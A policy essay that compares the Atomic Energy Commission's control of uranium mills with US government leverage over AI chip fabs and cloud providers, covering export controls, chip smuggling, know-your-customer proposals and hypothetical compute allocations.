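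Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. McGuire writes that Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

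The hearing did not establish how many chips had reached China. Senators repeatedly asked how many had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes Huang's answers as evasive. The AEC had to measure concentrate because it paid by the pound, but nobody in the US government needs to count Nvidia's chips to pay for them.

Location checks could help. A chip with its own secret key would answer a signed message from a server at a known place, and the server would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

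**distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2**

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The main island of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. The check fails if someone can copy the chip's key, and it can't locate a chip that never answers. It also doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet.

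The AEC also had licensing powers, but it had little need to rely on them while it was the only buyer. The uranium programme therefore offers little evidence about how well licences work when a product has many buyers and is worth smuggling.

### Controlling what fabs make

Fabs are easier to watch than chips because they are few and stay in one place. The United States regulates fabs in Taiwan and South Korea through its foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American export law to a foreign-made chip if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment derived from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that producing advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools. TSMC must therefore follow American licensing rules even when it ships a Taiwanese company's chip from Taiwan.

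This authority remains in force. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* expanded controls on chipmaking equipment and added new versions of the direct product rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the version for advanced chips.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 makes fabs responsible for checking their customers. Under earlier guidance, fabs were supposed to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A designer could get around this by ordering a die just below the limit and having another company package it into a more powerful product. Some designers' contracts also barred fabs from examining the design files.

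The 2025 rule starts from something a fab can see for itself, the manufacturing process it used. If it made a logic die with an advanced process, it must presume that the product is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence to go anywhere in the world. The presumption can be overcome in three ways:

- The designer is on a government list of approved designers, which began with 33 names, including Nvidia, Google's parent company and Apple.
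- The designer counts as authorised because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or another trusted place, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to give the fab information for the government.
- A packaging company on a second list, which began with 24 names, confirms that the finished product has few enough transistors.

For each authorised designer, the fab must report the designer's identity, the products and the quantities sold every three months. The bureau said it placed this duty on fabs because only a few can make such chips, and they can help verify a "much wider" set of designers and packagers. The AEC had similarly used the mills to reach the mines.

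The AEC's allocations after 1962 are the closest parallel to the rules for chip fabs, because both make the plant trace its output to a source the government knows. The allocations tied a mill's government sales to named mining properties. A fab can ship an advanced chip without a licence only if it can connect the chip to an acceptable designer or packager.

However, the allocations capped quantities, while the foundry rule sets no limit on how many chips TSMC can make for Nvidia. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through a front. It would not have prevented the sales to Megaspeed, because Nvidia was an approved designer and the problem arose after the chips had left the fab.

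The rule is still changing. Designers originally had to apply for approved status by 13 April 2026 to keep their authorised status for another 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. The November rule then narrowed the options for chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorised. McGuire welcomed the change but wrote that the government had not been fully enforcing the original restrictions.

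### Subsidies and the stake in Intel

The US government also pays companies to build fabs at home. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for this, and the government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion of it for fabs in Arizona. Recipients generally may not expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The act also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip plants. In July 2025, Congress raised it to 35 percent for plants whose construction begins by the end of 2026.

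In August 2025 the government agreed to convert $8.9 billion in support for Intel into 9.9 percent of the company's shares. About $5.7 billion came from grants Intel had not yet received, and the rest from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel's share of its fab business falls below 51 percent. That right discourages Intel from selling the fabs, but it doesn't let officials decide whose chips Intel makes.

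The AEC generally left mill companies to raise their own capital and paid only for the concentrate they delivered. A grant or share purchase puts more of the risk of failure on the government and still leaves the company without a customer.

Subsidies also give the government less influence over TSMC than purchases gave the AEC over a mill. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly $40.2 billion, according to TrendForce, more than the CHIPS Act provided for the whole manufacturing industry. By contrast, a mill in the 1950s received almost all its uranium income from the AEC.

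### Uranium in writing about AI policy

Writers on AI policy have often compared AI chips with uranium, but usually with enriched uranium or enrichment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", by tracking their location and preventing smuggling. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares enrichment with training an AI model, since each depends on an input that is hard to produce. It suggests that the United States and its allies could use their "chokehold on compute" to support an international agency.

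Sastry and colleagues had made the same comparison in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and pointed out a flaw in it. Uranium is the material that gets processed, whereas a chip processes data. On this reading, a chip corresponds to an enrichment machine and a fab to the factory that builds such machines. If the chip corresponds to enriched uranium instead, the fab is the enrichment plant, so the fab is not a mill in either case. The paper describes yellowcake as the product of mining and does not treat milling as a separate step.

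The comparison with mills, which does not come from this literature, is about how a government can use a few plants to influence many more businesses. It is not about the physical process, so some of the usual objections matter less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that inspectors can detect nuclear material at borders because it is radioactive, while chips give off no such signal. But the AEC tracked concentrate by measuring deliveries rather than by detecting radiation.

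*Keep the Future Human* argues that chips could be easier to control than uranium because designers can build security features into them. For example, a chip could be designed to connect only with chips on an approved list. Nothing similar was possible with uranium concentrate. A fab would be a natural place to make sure every chip had such a feature, although the designer would have to include it first.

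### Fabs against the five tests

The five tests used earlier for the mills show where the comparison holds.

| Test | Uranium mills | Leading fabs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Two private companies until June 1951, but 27 private mills in 1961 | One dominant company |
| Hard to replace | Mostly 10 to 15 months to build, once a company had ore | About four and a half years and $22 billion for a new plant |
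| Everything passes through | All but a little domestic uranium, but not imports | Nearly all advanced AI chips, except those made in China |
| Legal authority | Direct, over American companies | Partly indirect, through American technology |
| Measurable flows | Yes, by weight and chemical analysis | Wafers and transistor counts, but not the chip's later use |

Fabs are a better chokepoint than mills on the first two tests. A mill used ordinary equipment, whereas a fab needs ASML's machines and years of experience in making them work together. In this respect fabs are more like enrichment plants than mills.

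The United States refused new enrichment orders in 1974, which led other governments to build their own plants. Export controls may give China a similar reason to invest in fabs. Revenue at SMIC, China's largest foundry, rose 20 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, though TrendForce attributes this mainly to consumer electronics, networking products and supporting chips for AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* already counts China's Huawei among the largest designers of AI chips.

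Washington is trying to slow this through equipment controls. A bill called the MATCH Act would ban the export of ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. These are an older type than the machines used to make the most advanced chips. McGuire expected Congress to pass the bill by the end of 2026. The AEC, by contrast, helped new companies build mills.

The mills had a clear advantage on the fourth test. The AEC could put conditions in a contract with an American company and refuse to pay if the company ignored them. American authority over TSMC's Taiwanese fabs depends on the company's continued need for American technology and on Taiwan's cooperation. War or a blockade could stop production there, whatever the export rules required. American mills were valuable to the AEC because they could keep working if a war cut off imports.

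### Who promises to buy?

Uranium mills and chip fabs both need assured orders because most of the money is spent before the first sale. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and can process 25,000 wafers a month. Over five years it could make 1.5 million wafers, at a plant cost of about $13,300 each. If it ran half full, the plant cost would be about $26,700 per wafer. A 35 percent tax credit on the full cost of the plant would reduce these figures to about $8,700 and $17,300. Even with the credit, a half-empty fab would have a higher plant cost per wafer than a full one without it.

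The hypothetical uranium mill described earlier needed $3.00 from each ton of ore to repay its construction cost. Running half full would have doubled that to $6.00 and raised the price of its uranium by about 63 cents a pound, or 7 percent. A mill owner still wanted a contract, because the Commission was the only lawful buyer. A fab owner can sell to many customers, so filling the plant is the bigger concern.

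Private companies now make the kind of purchase commitments that the AEC once made. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia has secured CoWoS packaging for about 650,000 wafers in 2026, roughly half of expected output. Other chip designers have to compete for the rest. Commercially, Nvidia resembles the AEC more than today's US government does, although Nvidia is not the only buyer.

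Fabs can also sell to customers outside AI, and many of those that make AI chips also make phone and laptop processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025, compared with over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Some uranium mills could also sell vanadium, but vanadium alone could not keep most mills open in the late 1940s.

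A packaging plant may resemble a uranium mill more than a fab does, because limits on CoWoS packaging would fall almost entirely on AI chips and similar products, while limits on a fab's output would also affect phones and laptops. But packaging is easier to expand. Epoch AI identifies it as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC now aims to reach 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. A government that relied on controlling packaging might find it less scarce within a few years.

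The products also differ. The AEC could replace a pound of uranium oxide from one mill with a pound from another. A designer usually has to rework a chip to move it from TSMC to Samsung, so even a rival fab with spare capacity is not an immediate substitute. The AEC also owned the concentrate once it had paid for it. AI chips belong to a private company when the fab delivers them, and the government still has to worry about where they go next, so controlling fabs can reduce the need to track chips but can't remove it.

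The last important difference is that the AEC needed a company's consent to alter an existing mill contract, while the Commerce Department can change export rules by itself. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. This power lets the government respond quickly to new forms of smuggling, but it leaves a company deciding whether to spend $20 billion on a fab with much less protection than a mill owner had.

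### A Monticello for chips

The US government could build its own fab and hire a company to run it, as the AEC did with its uranium mill at Monticello. That mill supplied about 7 percent of the AEC's domestic uranium in fiscal 1950 to 1956. Zeng reports that TSMC aims to process 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres, so a fab with 7 percent of that capacity would process about 11,600 a month. Judging by the hypothetical $20 billion fab, it would cost at least $9 billion, and probably more because small fabs are less efficient.

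Such a fab would be less useful for developing new processes. The AEC could test resin-in-pulp at a small plant and share the results with every mill company. TSMC, Samsung and Intel keep their leading processes secret, so a public fab would have to license one or start several years behind. It might still be a good place to test security features that private designers have no commercial reason to try.

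Officials would also learn from a public fab what chips cost to make. The AEC used Monticello's cost data to negotiate concentrate prices. The US government doesn't negotiate most chip prices, but it could use the data to decide how large a subsidy a private fab needs. Owning shares in Intel is a poor substitute, since that alone doesn't give the government each plant's detailed accounts.

The strongest case for public ownership of the Monticello mill was that a public mill could take ore that private mills refused. Today's equivalent of that ore would be orders from universities, small designers and government laboratories that can't compete with Nvidia for capacity. A public fab could reserve capacity for them. But they would also need memory and packaging, which come from the same few suppliers, so a fab alone would not get them finished AI chips.

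## Is control of the mills like control of hyperscalers?

A hyperscaler resembles a uranium mill in some ways that a fab does not. A fab usually has little to do with a chip after delivering it, while a hyperscaler keeps the chip, meters its use and can shut a customer out. The AEC likewise had a continuing relationship with each mill and measured the mill's deliveries. But the AEC was the mills' only real customer until 1966, whereas hyperscalers sell most of their computing to private companies. In late 2026 the US government's power over cloud computing still comes mainly from its control of chip exports.

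### What a hyperscaler controls

A hyperscaler fills its data centres with AI chips and supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. Customers rent the chips and use them over the internet. The hyperscaler decides who gets access, and it has a record of how much computing each customer used because it bills by the hour.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that cloud access to chips is easier to control than sales of chips. Once a chip has been exported, the government cannot recall it or control how the buyer uses it, whereas a cloud customer has computing power only while the provider supplies it.

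Epoch AI attributes 71 percent of AI computing power to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, similar to the five largest milling companies' share of the AEC's uranium. But that figure includes chips the companies use themselves as well as chips they rent out. Meta uses most of its computing itself, and Google both rents out chips and trains its own models.

AI developers often rent computing power because data centres cost so much to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers were training advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. Some leading developers had close partnerships with hyperscalers, such as OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google.

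A large order from one developer can help a provider justify a new data centre, much as an AEC contract helped a company justify a mill. The developer is then the buyer, as the AEC was. The government is not a party to the contract, so it has to impose its conditions some other way.

### Know your customer

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on "know your customer" rules, which require banks to check who their clients are and report suspicious activity. American cloud providers had no such obligation in 2023, even when they rented out the most advanced chips.

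Under the proposal, a provider would identify a large customer's directors and its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It would check the names against government lists, ask what the computing was for, and find out whether the customer planned to rent it to someone else. It would then report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than the leading models normally need.

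The rules would apply only above a threshold, measured by the total number of calculations. A provider could estimate the total from its billing records:

**total operations = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved**

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the figure that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used in 2023 for reports on large training runs. A customer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that peak. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they reach the threshold in about 145 days. The provider could usually predict this, because customers often specify the total computing when they sign the contract.

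Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the amount of computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have exceeded it, and their developers could have afforded the paperwork. The threshold would have to change over time, since better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing.

Heim and colleagues proposed a broader role for providers. Besides keeping records and checking customers, they would protect developers' models from theft and restrict access for customers who broke the rules. The paper compares them to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when the law requires it. Since one provider serves many developers, a regulator could work with fewer companies.

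Providers can probably use technical data they already collect to distinguish training a model from inference (running a finished one). But they cannot tell what data a developer is training on, or whether the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities, without seeing its code and data. A regulator would therefore get good information about a project's size but much poorer information about its safety.

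Providers could also pass safety conditions on to developers. Egan and Heim suggest that if Congress made safety practices compulsory, a provider could check that a developer followed them before giving it access. The AEC could likewise have required mills to buy only from ventilated mines, but it never did.

### What the government did after 2023

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule for this in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers, because a domestic developer could also build a dangerous model.

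President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No general duty to report appears to have followed. As late as June 2026, two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

The Biden administration had taken a different approach in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025. Its worldwide licence requirement had exceptions for 18 allies and partners and for small shipments within a limit for each country. Companies could also apply for authorisation to build data centres abroad, subject to security standards and quotas. The rule also covered the export of some model weights, which are the numbers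 that a developer produces by training a model and needs to run it.

These quotas were probably the closest that American AI policy has come to the AEC's allocations. Unlike the rules for chip fabs, they would have limited quantities, and a hyperscaler would have had to plan its foreign data centres around the quotas.

The quotas never had a practical test, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 after industry and several allies objected.

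A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau did not regard cloud services as exports. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for a bill that would let the bureau require licences for remote access and punish violations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* applies to foreign persons who use a controlled item remotely over a network, so it would not create a general system for checking American developers.

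Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The House bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026, when senators were seeking tougher legislation (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

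In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security started asking companies that wanted to sell certain chips to China how the buyer would screen remote users. Applicants also had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to the bureau.

The Bureau of Industry and Security went much further in November. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to an overseas data centre to get a licence if the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

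Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H200s.

This limit is lower than the one in the 2023 order. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The November rule therefore covers far smaller customers than the 2023 order did, but only if they have ties to certain countries.

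The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting large amounts of computing to a Chinese company, its owner may need a licence even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Overseas operators must identify their customers, including those customers' indirect owners.

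The government has now required many cloud providers to check their customers for the first time, but only by attaching conditions to the chips. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it apparently leaves out chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company might still be able to rent those unless another rule prevents it, which is one reason the remote-access bills still matter. The rule may also face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable.

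### Ways around the provider

Cloud companies sell privacy, and some offer "confidential computing" designed so that even the provider cannot see a customer's data. Egan and Heim expected strong resistance to any rule that weakened this protection. They proposed relying on what the provider already knows: who pays, how many chips the customer uses and how those chips are connected. That seems reasonable for identity checks and for measuring computing use, but less convincing if the government wants to know what a model can do.

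Customers could also move to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim warned that a total ban on Chinese use of American clouds might cost American companies business and encourage China to build its own capacity. They preferred targeted restrictions and common standards with other countries. The November rule deals with part of the problem because it covers advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and the bureau has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. The bureau has much less influence over a Chinese cloud that uses Chinese chips.

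A customer might instead split its work among several providers. If the developer in the earlier example rented 5,000 chips from each of four companies, each provider would record 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. Banks faced the same problem when the United States required them to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some customers divided their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports, and Congress later made this a crime.

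Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a deposit. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large model required chips in the same place, though a developer could use different providers for separate projects or stages. The November rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and work as a single system. That test should stop an operator from dividing a large customer's work among its own connected sites, but may not catch a customer who uses several unrelated companies under different names.

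Providers could catch more of these customers by comparing records, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on this. Providers could instead report their large customers to a central government register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log all use under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified. Chips could also send usage reports to regulators automatically, which would reduce the need to trust providers' records.

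Some developers own their data centres and have no outside provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules by calling its work internal.

The AEC had a similar problem with mill companies that owned mines, and it gave those mines allocations too. But it could measure the concentrate directly. A company that reports its own computing use to a regulator has a reason to understate it, so the regulator would probably need inspectors or tamper-resistant meters.

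Providers' reports would also miss some specialised models that, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons without needing much computing. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover so many ordinary customers that the reports would be of little use.

### Passing rules to miners and customers

The proposed duties for cloud providers have close counterparts in the mill contracts.

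| Purpose | Mill under an AEC contract | Cloud provider under the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Identify smaller parties | Lists its own mining properties and gets approval for agreements with independent mines | Verifies large customers and their owners |
| Measure quantities | Delivers concentrate that the AEC weighs and samples | Counts the hours each customer uses its chips |
| Report to the government | Sends monthly operating data | Reports high-risk customers and large training runs |
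| Pass on conditions | Pays miners at least the scheduled prices, until 1962 | Checks that customers meet security or safety standards |
| Enforce the limits | Gets no payment for concentrate outside the allocations | Restricts or cuts off access |

Controlling either mills or hyperscalers lets the government avoid dealing separately with every small business. A cloud provider may keep better records than a mill did, because it would lose revenue if it lost track of its customers' computing hours. The Durango mill could not account for about 8 percent of the uranium it received.

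Mills also differed from hyperscalers in having only one buyer, the AEC. They collected ore from hundreds of mines, so the AEC needed to know where the uranium had come from, but it controlled what happened to the concentrate after delivery. A hyperscaler supplies computing to many customers, and the government wants to know who they are and what they do with it. Both can change after the contract begins, for example if a customer sells access to another company.

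The provider can end a developer's access at once, but it cannot take back a model that the developer has already trained and copied elsewhere. Cutting off access therefore works best before or during training. Afterwards, it can still make the model more expensive to run, because serving many users requires a lot of computing.

The most important difference is the source of the government's power. The AEC enforced its allocations by refusing to pay, a threat that weakened as private sales grew in the late 1960s. Hyperscalers are already in a commercial market, so in this respect they are more like the mills of 1969 than those of 1962.

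A government without that power as a buyer has to pass laws and enforce them with penalties. Egan and Heim note that American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. The AEC did not need to penalize one mill to deter the others, because it checked each delivery before paying for it.

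A mining company had little reason to build a mill without an AEC contract, but a customer that loses access to a cloud can build its own data centre without any such contract if it can get the chips. A government that wants to deny a particular company computing power therefore has to control chip sales as well as cloud access.

### An allocation clause for computing

From 1962 to 1968, a mill contract listed each mining property and the most uranium the AEC would buy from it. A similar clause in a hyperscaler's contract with the government could list each large AI developer and the maximum number of chip-hours the hyperscaler may supply to it each year. One chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour.

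Larch is a hypothetical AI developer with an allocation of 40 million chip-hours, enough to run about 4,600 chips all year. The cloud contract would need a factor to convert chip-hours into operations, just as the mill contracts used a recovery factor. With the chips in the earlier example, Larch could perform about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Larch pays an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The table compares it with Juniper, the hypothetical mine used earlier.

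| Output or use, as a share of the allocation | AEC pays the mill for Juniper's uranium | Larch pays the hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | $43,200 | $72 million |
| 100 percent | $72,000 | $120 million |
| 130 percent | $72,000 | $156 million |

The clause fails in the last row. If Juniper exceeds its allocation, the mill gets no more money from the AEC, so it has little reason to buy the extra ore. But the hyperscaler earns another $36 million when Larch exceeds its allocation, because the money comes from Larch, not the government.

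A fine could replace the AEC's refusal to pay, but it would have to be large. If the government had a one-in-four chance of detecting the extra use, the fine would have to exceed $144 million before the hyperscaler could expect to lose money by breaking the rule. This figure leaves out the hyperscaler's costs and the damage to its reputation. The threat of losing a licence might be more effective, although a government might hesitate to use it against a company that many hospitals, banks and public agencies depend on.

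The ban on substitution would also work differently. If Larch used only 60 percent of its allocation, the hyperscaler could not give the other 16 million chip-hours to another large developer. Unlike ore that Juniper left in the ground, unused chip-hours could not be saved for later. At $3 an hour, the hyperscaler could lose $48 million, unless it found enough small customers whose use did not count towards the limits. It would probably press the government to let it transfer unused allocations, which the AEC did not allow.

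Larch might also buy another 12 million chip-hours from a second provider. The AEC could have caught a mine that sold extra ore to a second mill, because it approved every ore purchase agreement and bought from all the mills. To do the same for computing, the government would need to give Larch a single allocation and make every provider report Larch's use against it. Even then, the total would leave out Larch's own data centres and any foreign cloud provider that did not take part.

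A chip-hour also has no stable value. A pound of U3O8 contained the same amount of uranium in 1962 as in 1968, but a newer chip does more work in an hour. Counting operations instead would account for faster chips, but not for better training methods. If Larch learned to train the same model with half as many operations, it could train twice as many such models with its allocation. The government would have to keep revising the limits, and developers would have a reason to hide their improvements.

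An AEC-style clause would work better for computing that the government itself buys, because an agency could refuse to pay for use outside the agreed limits. But a hyperscaler with enough private customers could turn down the agency's business if it disliked the terms. Few mills had that option before the late 1960s.
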